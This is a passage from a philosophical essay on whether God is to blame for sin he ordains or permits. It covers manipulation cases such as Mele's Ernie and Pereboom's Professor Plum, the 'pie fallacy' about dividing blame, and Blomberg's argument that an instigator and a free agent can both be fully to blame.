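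Even when the intentions match, causing a wrong rather than allowing it may still make a moral difference. Suppose a police officer leaves an unlocked car in the street, hoping that a known car thief will take it so that she can arrest him. Another officer spends a year teaching an honest man to covet cars, then leaves one for him. Both officers want a theft. Suppose also that both thieves are fully responsible for what they do. Many people would accept the first operation, but hardly anyone would accept the second, in which the officer has changed the man himself by making him a thief. This is a fair answer to Cowan's challenge, but it helps the Molinist only partly, because neither officer created the thief, whereas the Molinist's God created Judas when he could have created somebody else.

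Wainwright also objects that double effect applies only when every option does some harm, and that God had harmless options at the beginning. God could have created no free beings, or probably a less good world whose free beings never misused their freedom. Vicens replies that neither Aquinas's version of the principle nor a modern one by the philosopher Philippa Foot contains this restriction. She is right about Aquinas, who requires only a grave enough reason. Her reply works less well for Foot. As Vicens reports it, Foot's principle permits the least harmful of several ways of allowing harm, so it does not by itself permit a more harmful one.

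Vicens grants that the principle may be mistaken. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade seems to intend his own death as a means of saving his friends, and nobody thinks he acts wrongly. One could add an exception for harm to oneself, but killing in self-defence raises the same difficulty, since the defender may intend the attacker's death and still be justified. If so, the last condition, that the agent had a good enough reason, may matter most.

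### What reason could each God have?

Vicens takes two tests for such a reason from the philosopher Michael Murray. The evil must be necessary for some good, and that good must sufficiently outweigh the evil. A surgeon who operates when a pill would have worked fails the first test. A surgeon who puts a patient through months of misery to remove a harmless lump fails the second.

The determining God has trouble with the first test. The good usually said to be worth so much sin is freedom, but on a compatibilist view God could have had that without the sin, by determining Judas to stay loyal freely. In *Moral Luck, Free Will Theodicies, and Theological Determinism*, Swenson identifies another kind of reason for allowing evil that the determinist cannot give. It appeals to a good that would have come from someone's preventing the evil, rather than a good that comes out of the evil. In his example,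 Eleanor sees Chidi drowning and can rescue him. It would be good for her to be responsible for his survival, and God may run the risk that she will fail in order to give her the chance. If she does fail, nothing good need come of Chidi's death. A determining God, however, could have given Eleanor the responsibility without the risk.

Reasons of this second kind have two further advantages. They let people say that some evils simply made the world worse, and they explain why God's reason for holding back does not justify Eleanor in doing the same, since she achieves the good God had in mind only if she jumps in.

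A determinist can still appeal to goods that come out of evils. Byerly (2017), in *Free Will Theodicies for Theological Determinists*, starts from the theologian John Hick's argument that people acquire virtues such as courage only by facing real danger. Byerly says that nothing in this argument requires their brave choices to be undetermined. He extends it to sin, since nobody can learn to forgive unless somebody has done wrong. He admits that this doesn't explain the sins of people who are given an opportunity to develop a virtue and respond badly. Vicens accepts that forgiveness and mercy require sin, but doubts that they justify ordaining it, especially in the case of the worst crimes, such as massacres.

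Swenson's kind of reason fits open theism better than it fits Molinism. The open theist's God gave Judas a chance to be loyal and could hope that Judas would take it. The Molinist's God knew before creating Judas that Judas would not, so he ran no risk and could not have acted for the sake of a loyalty he knew would never exist. At most he could say that leaving people free is worthwhile on the whole, even when he knows a particular person will fail.

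The Molinist's God has one excuse that the determining God lacks, since on the Molinist view it is not up to God what Judas would freely do. Alvin Plantinga has argued that, for all we know, any free person God could have created would have done wrong at some point. In that case God could not have created a world of free people without sin. The determining God faces no such limit. The parity argument works best against Molinists, who agree with determinists that God is certain of what will happen, but this difference keeps it from quite succeeding even there. It works worst against open theists, though they have to answer Curley's charge of recklessness.

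### No duties, or unknown reasons

Some determinists prefer to defend God without looking for his reasons. Hugh McCann, who compared God to a novelist, argued that God cannot do wrong because he is not subject to morality. In McCann's view, to sin is to defy God's commands. McCann says he can oblige his teenage son to be home by midnight, but he cannot create a duty for himself by ordering himself to get up when the alarm rings. Likewise, neither God nor anyone else has authority over God, so God has no command to break.

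Vicens replies that a command never creates a duty by itself. If a stranger tells you to go home, you don't have to go. The son in McCann's example has to obey because he lives in his father's house and his father will wait up for him, and similar considerations might bind God too. The Bible also describes God making promises, which suggests that he can bind himself.

A more serious problem is that a God with no duties deserves no moral praise either. When most theists call God good, they mean more than that nobody is entitled to give him orders. McCann admitted that his argument offers little reassurance about whether God cares for us. He then suggested that people must know what it is to be God's enemies before they can truly become his friends. Vicens points out that this looks like a moral justification, which a being beyond morality could neither need nor have.

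Other believers say that God has reasons we cannot know. A small child in pain may not see why her parents allow it, but that is poor evidence that they have no reason. Determinists and their opponents can both say this, but Vicens argues that it commits determinists to more. Someone who thinks God only permits a child's murder can hold that God had good reason not to intervene, but that the murder itself served no purpose and any witness should have stopped it. A determinist has to believe that the murder, or something as bad, was needed for a greater good. She must then both condemn the murder and be glad of it, which Vicens calls "double-mindedness".

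A determinist can answer that we should follow God's commands, whatever his hidden plans may be. Those commands are enough to guide a witness, who knows that she ought to intervene, but they do not settle how she should feel afterwards if she failed and the child died. Christians already deplore Judas's betrayal and give thanks for what came of it, but the determinist has to respond to every sin in this way. Appealing to unknown reasons does not answer Byrne either, if he takes Paul's rule to have no exceptions, because the rule then forbids doing evil for any hidden end, however good.

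### What parity would prove

If these differences turn out not to matter, a God who knowingly allows a betrayal is exactly as much to blame as one who ordains it, but both could still be to blame. A believer who is sure that God was right to let Judas act would conclude that God could also have been right to ordain the act, while someone who is sure that ordaining a betrayal is wicked would conclude that allowing it was wicked too. An atheist may welcome the parity argument, because it extends a complaint against Calvinists to nearly all theists.

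Cowan's post defers the question of whether God is blameworthy for his part in sin, and claims only that libertarians face it too. Like Helm's reply to Flew, the argument can answer an opponent who believes that allowing sin is innocent, but it doesn't help against Hume's opponent, who did not believe this.

The argument would apply not only to God but to any agent with enough foresight and power to prevent a wrong, including a superintelligence that could change people but refrained. Hume allowed limited creatures to plead ignorance and lack of power. The neighbour who took the job can use that excuse, but an agent who knew the date of each robbery and could easily prevent it could not.

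## Is a person to blame for a choice that someone else designed?

Most theological determinists want to say that Judas deserved blame for betraying Jesus, even though God had settled before Judas was born that he would do it. This requires compatibilism, and one of the main modern arguments against compatibilism uses very similar stories, called manipulation cases. In these cases, a shaper causes someone else to make a certain choice. The chooser still meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility, because he reasons normally, wants to do what he does, and acts under no threat. If he is not to blame, then meeting those conditions is not enough to make someone responsible.

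As De Marco and Cyr (2024) explain in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, the dispute is about direct responsibility. A driver too drunk to steer may be to blame for a crash only because he was to blame for drinking. In a manipulation case, the question is whether the person deserves blame for the choice itself.

### Diana and Ernie

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and its exact present state. She works out that if she assembles a zygote (a fertilised egg) in a particular way inside a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man, Ernie, whose act will bring about the event. She makes the zygote, and thirty years later Ernie does what she planned. Mele doesn't specify the act, but in a later version by Patrick Todd, it is the selfish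 murder of a man called Jones.

In the passage that John Martin Fischer quotes in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), Mele describes Ernie as mentally healthy, self-controlled and good at deliberating, with beliefs that help him deliberate well. Ernie acts because he judges it best to. Mele later adds that Diana planned everything else Ernie does too, to rule out the reply that he was at least free in the rest of his life.

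Mele draws this argument from the story:

1. Ernie is neither free nor morally responsible for anything, because of how his zygote came about in a deterministic universe.
2. Ordinary zygotes in a deterministic universe form without a Diana, but this difference in origin does not matter for the freedom or responsibility of the people they become.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and moral responsibility.

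To support the no-difference premise, Mele imagines a second deterministic universe in which an identical zygote forms in the ordinary way and Ernie lives exactly the same life. Ernie has no say in either universe over what produced the zygote, what the rest of the universe was like at the time, or what the laws of nature are. It is hard to see how Diana's role could change what he deserves thirty years later.

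The premise about Ernie rests on how readers react to the story. Mele is unsure of the premise, so he does not accept the conclusion, but the argument is one reason he does not endorse compatibilism. He also warns that a reader who excuses Ernie only because she already thinks determinism rules out responsibility has learned nothing from the story.

### Professor Plum's four cases

Derk Pereboom argues for incompatibilism with a series of cases. In each, Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons and meets the compatibilist's conditions for moral responsibility.

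1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain at any time by remote stimulation. Just before he starts to reason about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning so egoistic that he is certain to decide to kill White. Without the button he would not have done it.
2. Plum's manipulators programme him in advance to reason in the way they want.
3. Plum grows up in an egoistic society that instils the same tendencies in him.
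4. Plum comes to have those tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world, with no manipulators at all.

Pereboom expects readers to excuse Plum in the case of the button. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters, so readers must excuse Plum in every case, including the one set in the ordinary world. The best explanation for why Plum is not to blame, he says, is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in every case.

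The mother who raised her son to be a thief would come somewhere between the programmers and the egoistic society. Like the programmers, she intends the result, but she relies on teaching and praise, which cannot guarantee it.

### What is supposed to excuse Ernie?

Kristin Mickelson (2015), in *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, objects that Mele's conclusion does not follow from his premises. His conclusion that determinism "rules out" freedom means that determinism makes freedom impossible, but his premises show at most that the two never occur together. For example, no prisoner can fly, but imprisonment is not the reason, since people outside prison can't fly either.

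Mickelson argues that to reach the stronger conclusion, a critic of compatibilism must add a premise specifying what deprives Ernie of freedom and defend it as the best explanation. She thinks a good rival to determinism is constitutive luck, the fact that Ernie did not make himself the kind of person he is. If that is what excuses him, it would also excuse people in an indeterministic universe, so nobody would ever be free, and determinism would not be what takes away their freedom. Pereboom's argument does include an explanation, but Mele has questioned it by altering the cases so that nothing determines Plum's decision, yet Plum still seems unfree.

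This objection is serious for philosophers who want to know what threatens freedom, but it does little to help theological determinists. They want to know whether sinners deserve blame in a world where God determines everything, and the weaker conclusion already implies that sinners don't. If constitutive luck is the problem, believers who reject determinism face it too, because on their view people do not create themselves either.

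In *Aborting the zygote argument*, Stephen Kearns (2011) presents critics of compatibilism with a dilemma. If Ernie is unfree simply because his acts are determined, the argument is circular. If he is unfree because Diana manipulated him, then ordinary people, whom nobody manipulated, differ from him in the relevant way. Kearns also describes an Ernie whose acts are not determined. Every few seconds there is a small chance that he will be incapacitated, but it never happens, and he does everything Diana planned. Anyone who still excuses this Ernie must have a reason other than determinism.

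Todd answers by dropping the word "because" from the premise about Ernie. He thinks we can be confident, before we know why, that Ernie is not responsible and that he is no worse placed than anyone else in a deterministic world. That seems fair, since a doctor can be sure that two patients have the same illness before she knows its cause. But the argument then depends heavily on the judgment that Ernie is not responsible, which many compatibilists reject.

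### Holding Ernie responsible

Compatibilists who say that the designed person is still responsible take what philosophers call the hard line. Harry Frankfurt took it in nearly every such case. In his view, how freely someone acts depends on what is going on in their mind around the time they act, and how those conditions came about makes no difference.

Fischer defends the hard line that Ernie is responsible by starting with ordinary parents and then replacing them with Diana. In a deterministic universe, John and Mary's contraception fails and they have a son, Ernie. Thirty years later he performs an act, and he meets whatever conditions a compatibilist sets for responsibility. Fischer is inclined to call him responsible and thinks the failed contraception is obviously irrelevant. He thinks it also wouldn't matter if the couple had wanted a child, or a particular sort of child, or even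 if they had conceived Ernie when they did believing and intending that he would perform this very act. Fischer sees no reason to change his verdict if Diana takes the couple's place.

He then gives a second version in which a random-number generator determines whether a robot implants a zygote in Mary or in another woman. The robot has no plans for anyone. If Ernie can be responsible when the robot implants the zygote that becomes him, Fischer asks, how could it matter if Diana implanted it with detailed plans for his future?

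Fischer thinks the two ways of telling the story weaken each other and lead to a stalemate, and he does not claim to have proved compatibilism. A critic can reply that John and Mary had an intention but no real control over which child they got, whereas Diana designed Ernie knowing that he would kill Jones. People may be reacting to this added control when Diana replaces the couple. Fischer would answer that her control changes nothing in Ernie's mind, which brings the argument back to Frankfurt's claim.

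Michael McKenna works through Pereboom's series in reverse, starting with the ordinary deterministic world. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible there, so she should be undecided. Since Pereboom himself says that neighbouring cases do not differ in any relevant way, she should stay undecided about every case back to the one with the button. McKenna also points to real people who change radically without having foreseen or controlled the change, as some new parents and religious converts report. We usually still hold them responsible for what they do afterwards. These are his best examples, but they are less extreme than the button case, and most people would hesitate to hold a convert responsible if a neuroscientist had produced the new faith.

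Someone who takes the hard line must still explain why so many people want to excuse Ernie. One suggestion is that they see Diana is to blame and wrongly infer that Ernie is not, when both might be. Mele guards against this mistake by allowing that Diana may be "stark raving mad", so that she is not responsible either. Other philosophers concede that manipulation lessens blame. McKenna thinks a woman whose values were changed overnight is as responsible as anyone else for what she does next, but she is responsible for fewer things because she is not responsible for the character she acts from. Montminy and Tinney argue that Plum deserves less blame in the button case because doing the right thing is harder for him than for most people.

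Todd argues from such concessions that compatibilism is false. If Ernie deserves even slightly less blame because of how he came about, and ordinary people in a deterministic world are like him, then determinism reduces everyone's blame. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney each reply that a compatibilist can accept this reduction. They seem right, since people who deserve somewhat less blame than we thought still deserve some.

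### Chuck and Sally

Other compatibilists take the soft line. They agree that the manipulated person is excused and look for a difference between him and ordinary people. Much of the debate about this view uses another pair of characters from Mele.

Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but had misgivings about it, so he freely set out to get rid of his misgivings, and succeeded. Today he stalked and killed a homeless man. Sally was one of the kindest people on earth when she went to bed last night. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased her values and gave her Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She woke up surprised to find that she wanted to kill her neighbour George. She thought it over, found that the desire fitted her values perfectly, and killed him that afternoon.

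Chuck and Sally have much the same values and the same ability to reason about them. Frankfurt's view gives no reason to treat them differently, but many people blame Chuck and excuse Sally. If these people are right, responsibility depends partly on how a person acquired the values they act on.

One explanation appeals to bypassing. People can usually assess their values, revise them, and decide whether to keep them. Chuck used these capacities to become what he is, while the psychologists bypassed Sally's. *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* considers the simple rule that nobody acts freely on an attitude acquired through bypassing that she neither arranged nor consented to. That rule would excuse too much, since many everyday influences may work in the same way. In another of Mele's cases, Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months, and a manipulator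 flashes subliminal messages that give him a mild, resistible urge to eat one. It would be odd to say that Carl's responsibility for giving in depends on whether the messages caused the urge or it arose in the ordinary way. Bypassing theorists therefore look for a larger change, such as Sally's.

Their theory excuses Sally but not Ernie. Diana acted before Ernie had any capacities to bypass, and those he later developed worked as well as anyone's. The thief's mother also began teaching her son before he could assess what she taught him. A bypassing theorist who wants to excuse the thief would have to look at her later methods, such as keeping him away from anyone who might have disagreed with her.

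### Blaming the manipulator's presence

Other defenders of the soft line say that Ernie and Sally are excused because of their relation to another agent. Gideon Yaffe gives the example of a child whom someone shuts in a dark room from an early age to make him too docile ever to threaten a monarch. Yaffe compares him with a child confined in the same way by misfortune. If the unlucky child began to develop differently, nothing would stop him, but the captor would notice any change in his victim and correct it, so "fewer lives are available" to the victim. The same is true of the thief if his mother corrected him whenever he drifted towards honesty.

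Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias ask instead which cause an act depends on most securely. Suppose Ernie is about to act when a text message tells him his sister has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets what he was doing and walks away. Ernie's decision could not have allowed for the message, but Diana would have foreseen it and built a different zygote. His act therefore depends more securely on her decision than on his own, and Deery and Nahmias conclude that she, not Ernie, is its source.

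Markus Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, attacks Mele's no-difference premise. Diana controls thirty years of Ernie's life by arranging a single cell, which works only if everything he will meet fits the nature she gives him. The person and his circumstances are "made for each other". For all we know, nobody has matched ordinary people to their circumstances in this way. Schlosser grants that some arranging is harmless. If Diana merely sets up a situation in which a man will make and break a promise, and he is the sort of person who would break it anyway, he is as responsible as if the situation had come about by chance. But Schlosser thinks the case is different if she also arranges all the circumstances that formed him.

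The standard objection to all these views uses a similar case with a natural cause instead of psychologists. Natalie was as kind as Sally until an electromagnetic storm passed over her house in the night and changed her in the same way. She too kills her neighbour the next day. Most people who excuse Sally also excuse Natalie, even though nobody manipulated her. Deery and Nahmias accept that Natalie is responsible. That is hard to accept, because neither woman had any say in what happened to her, and the storm left Natalie with the same values that the psychologists gave Sally.

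De Marco and Cyr's *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) adds several cases that are harder to dismiss, because they include a manipulator. In one, Sally's psychologists want her to kill George but make a mistake, and she kills her neighbour Henry instead. In another, they have the wrong address and operate on Sally when they meant to operate on someone else. Sally seems no more to blame than before, but nobody intended what she did. In a third case, a trainee surgeon tries the same operation on Nelida and succeeds by luck; most of his later patients die. He had so little control over the result that Nelida's killing depends more securely on her decision than on his. On Deery and Nahmias's view she should therefore be responsible, although her values changed as suddenly as Sally's. The excuse also cannot depend on the manipulator standing by to make corrections,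 because Ernie would seem no guiltier if Diana died the moment she had made the zygote.

Robyn Repko Waller's view avoids the problem of the lucky surgeon. She holds that people deserve less blame for an act if someone else intended it and brought it about by intervening. Her view implies that someone deserves less blame for eating a chocolate bar if a friend suggested it. Waller can say the reduction is tiny, but De Marco and Cyr reply that nothing in her conditions explains why Ernie's reduction should be so much larger.

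The main cases compare as follows.

| Case | What made the person a killer | On a bypassing view | On a view that focuses on the manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally | Psychologists replaced her values overnight | Excused | At least partly excused |
| Natalie | A storm made the same change | Excused | Usually not excused |
| Ernie | Diana designed him before birth | Not excused | At least partly excused |
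| Nelida | An unskilled surgeon had one lucky success | Excused | Depends on the version |

De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing view has some counterintuitive result. Bypassing theorists have trouble with Ernie, but they can deal with storms, slips and lucky surgeons. De Marco and Cyr note in their later survey, *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* (2024), that Yaffe's view handles some of the slips better than its rivals do. The captor in Yaffe's example produces in his victim a general way of responding to reasons, which stays with the victim whatever he does next. But on Yaffe's view, Sally has no excuse if her surgeons bungle the operation so badly that she runs off with a travelling theatre troupe. One could accept both kinds of excuse, and say that people are less to blame if someone bypassed their capacities or designed their lives. That would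 cover Sally, Natalie and Ernie, but it would be disastrous for a theological determinist.

### Trouble for libertarians

Manipulation cases raise difficulties for libertarians about free will as well as for compatibilists. In a case that De Marco and Cyr adapt from Mele, Paru starts out as sweet as Sally was and undergoes the same treatment, but her world is not deterministic. Up to the last moment she might kill one neighbour, kill his twin, or fall unconscious, and nothing in the past or the laws of nature settles which. She kills the first neighbour. Paru seems no more to blame than Sally, even though she could have done otherwise in the sense that many libertarians require. If manipulation excuses her, it does so even though her action was not determined.

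Some philosophers conclude that libertarians have lost their advantage, and others that nobody is responsible for anything. In *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, Taylor Cyr offers a case that he thinks is a problem for every libertarian theory. But De Marco and Cyr say it is hard to construct a version of Ernie's case that works like Paru and Sally's, where the designed person meets the libertarian's conditions and still seems excused. They know of only one detailed attempt.

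This matters for theology because a God who creates people is more like Diana than like the psychologists. The Molinist's God is closest to a libertarian Diana, but a Molinist can say that Judas could have stayed loyal even if God had done everything the same, which a theological determinist cannot say about anyone.

### If Diana is God

A secular compatibilist who excuses Ernie can still blame his neighbours, because they have no Diana. But if God determines everything, everyone is in Ernie's position, since God gave each person a nature, arranged the circumstances to fit it, and knew every act that would follow. A critic no longer needs the separate premise that ordinary people are relevantly like Ernie, because this view already implies it. The soft line that focuses on the manipulator is therefore very damaging for the believer, because if Ernie is excused on the grounds that another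 agent intended and ensured his act, so is everyone who has ever sinned.

A theological determinist might answer that God is not a manipulator. Hugh McCann's comparison with a novelist was meant to show this, but God's will is as far outside our control as Diana's. Jason Turner has proposed a more moderate view, which Vicens describes in her encyclopedia article. He suggests that determined acts can be free as long as they do not depend on another's will, and that whether they do may depend on why God created a world containing them. If God chose this world because Judas would betray Jesus, Judas was not free, but he could have been if God chose it for some other reason and the betrayal merely came with it. Many Christians believe that God did intend the betrayal as a means of saving people, and if so, Turner's view would excuse Judas. Vicens also finds it implausible that God's reasons,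 or events before a person's birth, should settle whether that person's acts are free.

The remaining option is the hard line about Ernie, which a believer can combine with a bypassing view. She can then excuse Sally, whose values someone replaced overnight, and still blame Judas, who developed his greed in the usual human way. Lynne Rudder Baker, a Christian compatibilist, gives conditions that yield roughly this result. A person wills an act freely if she wills it, wants to will it, wills it because she wants to, and would still have willed it if she had known where that want came from. Baker does not think it matters whether the want came ultimately from God or from nature.

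The condition about knowledge is a good test for the thief. If someone shows him his mother's plan on the morning of the robbery and he goes home horrified, the robbery was never fully his own idea. If he goes ahead anyway, it is much harder to call him her puppet. The test is less useful for Ernie, because Diana decided how he would react to such news when she decided everything else about him. Judas would pass it if he would still have chosen to betray Jesus after learning that God gave him the wish to do so.

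McKenna's argument helps this believer less than it helps a secular compatibilist. He begins with a deterministic world without manipulators, but a theological determinist does not believe that such a world exists. She has to begin with everyday life, where she already blames robbers and traitors without asking how the universe began. She can argue, as Hume did, that remote speculation should not change this. If she later comes to believe that God designed them, she can conclude that being designed is no excuse. Her position is consistent, but it will persuade few people who thought Ernie was innocent. It also commits her to saying that if a goddess designed a man to commit murder, he would fully deserve his punishment.

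Hard theological determinists avoid that commitment by accepting that Ernie and everyone else are innocent. Pereboom claims that nobody deserves blame in the *basic* sense, which means just because of the moral quality of what they did and not because of any good that blaming might do. He argues that most of what matters in religion survives. On his view, murder is still bad. Someone who sees that she has failed to live by her own principles can feel guilty, and her victim can forgive her by resolving not to let what she did keep them at odds. God can command, judge and punish to improve people's characters.

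Vicens reports that some critics doubt whether people can really repent, or resolve to change, if they think they never deserved blame or lack the control Pereboom denies them. A Christian also has to explain what the New Testament means by freedom in Christ. Pereboom can point out that a resolution may change how someone behaves even if God determined that she would make it. He has more difficulty preserving punishment in its traditional form. If its purpose is to improve sinners, it has to leave them a chance to improve, and it is difficult to see how final damnation could do that. On Pereboom's view, nobody would deserve the wrath to which the Westminster divines say God ordains part of mankind.

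## Does blame move to the shaper, or do both carry it?

People who learn that a thief's mother raised him to steal tend to blame her more and him less, as if some of his guilt had passed to her. Hume's opponent reasons this way when he moves from saying that God shares the sinner's guilt to saying that God is accountable and the sinner is not. A defender of God can reason in the opposite direction and argue that because Judas was fully to blame for the betrayal, no blame was left for God. Both arguments assume that there is a fixed amount of blame for a deed.

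### The pie fallacy

The philosopher Alex Kaiserman uses the term "pie fallacy" for the assumption that responsibility for an outcome is like a pie, so that a larger slice for one person leaves less for everyone else. He develops an idea of Michael Zimmerman's into an alternative principle, which he calls individualism. It holds that how responsible someone is for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome, and the relations between them, and not on how responsible anyone else is.

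He asks us to imagine an assassin who shoots a man dead. In a second version, another assassin fires too, and both bullets strike at the same moment, each with enough force to kill. The first assassin has done exactly what he did before, so it would be strange to say that the second shot halved his responsibility. The second assassin is no less responsible than the first. Each is fully responsible, so there is twice as much responsibility in total as when only one man fired.

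In a third version, the victim is so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him. Kaiserman thinks each assassin is now less responsible for the death, because his shot only helped to cause it. The other man's guilt makes no difference, so the two are not sharing a pie, though it looks that way. If the second gun had been lying on a shelf and had gone off by accident, the first assassin's responsibility would be the same.

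Individualism allows that one person can cause another to have an excuse. If someone slips a man a drug that makes him uncontrollably violent, the man is not responsible for hurting people. But he is excused because he had no control over what he did, and a brain disease could have given him the same excuse when no one else was to blame.

A hundred people can each deserve severe blame for the same murder, so there is no fixed total of blame to divide among them. The picture of blame as a pie may be tempting because some other consequences of responsibility are limited. On the usual view, if two people owe a victim compensation, their payments must add up to what the victim lost, so when one pays more the other pays less.

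### Stringer and Omar

If blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among people, a shaper and the person she shapes could both be fully to blame. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that sometimes they are. His main example borrows characters from the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved, and that Omar thinks the death was an accident. He also knows Omar well enough to judge that Omar would kill Mouzone with a probability of 0.8 if Omar learned the truth, so he tells him. Omar feels a desire for revenge that he could resist, freely decides to act on it, and shoots Mouzone dead.

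In the comparison case, Stringer himself points a gun at Mouzone. If Stringer pulls the trigger, the probability that Mouzone will die is again 0.8. He pulls it, and Mouzone dies. Blomberg claims that Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in both cases.

He begins with conditions that he thinks are jointly enough to make someone responsible for an act:

1. The person has direct control over the act.
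2. He is aware of what he is doing.
3. He is aware of its moral significance.
4. He can feel and understand moral emotions such as guilt and indignation.
5. The desires or values that move him are his own, and nobody gave them to him by bypassing his reasoning.

To be blameworthy, he must also meet two further conditions:

6. The act is wrong.
7. It shows ill will, indifference or a lack of concern for others or for morality.

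The first condition covers very little, because people directly control only their decisions and the movements of their bodies. Once Stringer has bent his finger, it is no longer up to him whether a bird flies into the path of the bullet. Blomberg adds a principle about results to explain how Stringer can be to blame for a death as well as for bending his finger. Suppose a person is blameworthy for an act partly because he intended a certain result and foresaw that the act would probably have it. If the act then has that result in roughly the way he expected, he is blameworthy for the result too.

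This principle applies to both cases. Stringer directly controls his finger when he shoots, and his lips and tongue when he talks to Omar. Each time, he moves his body to bring about Mouzone's death, correctly foresees how it will probably happen, and shows the same ill will towards Mouzone. If that is enough to make him blameworthy for the killing when a bullet comes between the movement and the death, Blomberg sees no reason why it should not be enough when Omar does. Blomberg calls this the symmetry argument.

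It concludes that Stringer is *fully* but not *solely* to blame. A person is fully to blame if he has no excuse and deserves blame in proportion to the badness he intended and foresaw. Omar is also fully to blame, because he meets all the conditions too. The two need not deserve equal blame, since each answers for his own will. If Omar kills Mouzone with a cruelty that Stringer had no reason to expect, only Omar is to blame for the cruelty.

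The argument assumes that people can be to blame for outcomes that depend partly on luck. Some philosophers deny this and say that we are responsible only for what we directly control. They would blame neither Stringer for the death itself, but would have no obvious reason to treat the two differently.

Other critics object to treating a free person as a link in a causal chain, the way a bullet is. Some say nothing can cause a free act. Blomberg answers that one event can cause another without making it inevitable. Suppose Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the only antidote. It is up to Omar whether the poisoning causes a death, but if Mouzone dies, nobody doubts that Stringer's poison killed him. Similarly, it can be up to Omar whether Stringer's words cause a shooting.

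Another objection is that plans involving other people are fragile. Omar might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias think that a person is responsible for a result only if nothing earlier causes it more reliably than his own conduct does. They say that the goddess Diana is therefore the true source of Ernie's crime. But the most reliable cause of a free act is usually the agent's own intention, so on their view Omar's decision relieves Stringer of responsibility. Blomberg replies that their Diana is more powerful than the one in Alfred Mele's original story. Mele's Diana makes a single zygote, and almost any disturbance over the next thirty years would have ruined her plan. On Deery and Nahmias's theory, she would not be responsible for the killing, though she planned it and knew it would happen. Blomberg concludes that what matters is foresight,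 which usually goes with reliability but can exist without it.

This is a good answer, but the sixth condition remains a weak point. Revealing a murderer's identity to a man who is grieving the victim is less clearly wrong than shooting someone. Blomberg says that bending a finger is wrong when it causes a death that the agent intended and foresaw, and the same could hold for telling the truth. But someone who thinks that Omar alone answers for what he does with the truth will not agree that his decision makes it wrong to tell him. Such a critic will think the symmetry argument assumes part of what it is supposed to prove.

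The mother's case is easier to judge, since hardly anyone thinks she was entitled to teach her son to despise shopkeepers. On this argument, if God determined the betrayal to bring about something better, Judas's freedom would not protect God from blame, because God intended the betrayal and foresaw it with certainty. But God would be to blame only if determining it was wrong and showed ill will or a lack of concern, which believers deny.

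### A free act that breaks the chain

English-speaking lawyers have a rule that conflicts with Blomberg's conclusion. As the legal scholar Glanville Williams describes it, if a second person commits the crime, and he is a sane adult who knows what he is doing and was not pressured by the first, he "replaces him as the responsible actor". Lawyers say that the second person's act breaks the chain between what the first person did and the harm. Blomberg calls this rule the autonomy doctrine and says he knows of no legal system that would convict Stringer for telling Omar the truth.

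Blomberg argues that the rule should not guide moral judgment. If Stringer were the head of a gang and ordered one of his men to shoot Mouzone, few people would doubt that Stringer was responsible for the killing. The same is true if Mouzone is innocent of the earlier murder and Stringer uses forged evidence to convince Omar that he did it. In the forgery case, an American court could convict Stringer of instigating murder. A German court could go further and convict both men as perpetrators, under a doctrine called "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator". But Stringer can predict what Omar will do equally well whether he lies or tells the truth, and he wants Mouzone dead either way. Blomberg sees no difference between the two cases that would make Stringer to blame for the killing in only one of them.

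A defender of the rule might say that Omar is less to blame because he has been deceived, and that this leaves room for Stringer to be more to blame. Blomberg points out that this is the pie fallacy again. The German doctrine avoids the fallacy by allowing each man to be fully guilty of the same murder.

Blomberg grants that the rule may still make sense as law. Courts judge from outside and after the event, and can rarely tell what a person foresaw when he passed on true information. Orders and lies are better evidence of a bad plan. One could add that without such a rule, a newspaper might hesitate to name a corrupt official for fear of what a reader might do. None of this excuses a person who publishes an activist's address hoping that somebody will attack her.

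Kaiserman also denies that a free act is special. He describes a man who plants a bomb and lights the fuse, which fizzles out. A passing enemy of the victim relights it, and the victim dies. The bomber seems less responsible than if his own flame had reached the bomb. But his responsibility seems equally reduced if lightning relights the fuse, and lightning cannot take on anyone's guilt. He is less responsible in both cases because his own act was not enough to cause the death.

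But Kaiserman's account may assign Stringer less responsibility than Blomberg's does. He observes that we hold the first person fully responsible when the second responds in a normal or proper way. If a passenger fears for his life, jumps from a recklessly driven car and breaks his leg, we hold the driver fully responsible. Murdering someone out of revenge is not a proper response to bad news. If that matters more than whether Stringer foresaw the murder, his words only contributed to it. I would give foresight more weight, at least where the first person was counting on the improper response.

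### Making someone guilty

Blomberg suggests that Stringer may also be to blame for corrupting Omar, who would not have been guilty of this murder without him. Edwards likewise counted making someone wicked as a separate wrong. Corrupting Omar wrongs Omar himself, whereas Stringer's share in the killing wrongs Mouzone.

Someone can be to blame for corrupting a person's character without sharing the blame for a crime, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the thief finds the shop locked, gives up, and dies of a fever that night without ever having stolen anything as an adult. His mother is not to blame for any robbery, but she still made her son into someone who wanted to rob people. Now suppose a stranger tells a practised burglar that the shopkeeper is away, hoping he will burgle the shop, and he does. The stranger shares the blame for the burglary but has done little to the burglar's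 character, which was already bad.

Stringer falls between these two. Omar was violent before they spoke, so Stringer gave him a motive and an occasion but didn't change his values. The mother gave her son his values. If corrupting someone is worse the more deeply it changes them, she may have wronged her son more than Stringer wronged Omar, even though robbery is a lesser crime than murder.

Distinguishing these wrongs helps explain some reactions that look like pie thinking. When people hear about the thief's childhood and become angrier with his mother, they may be responding to what she did to him, not shifting blame for the robbery from him to her. They may also sympathize with him because they see him as her victim, though he can be her victim and still be to blame for the robbery.

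### Less to blame, but still to blame

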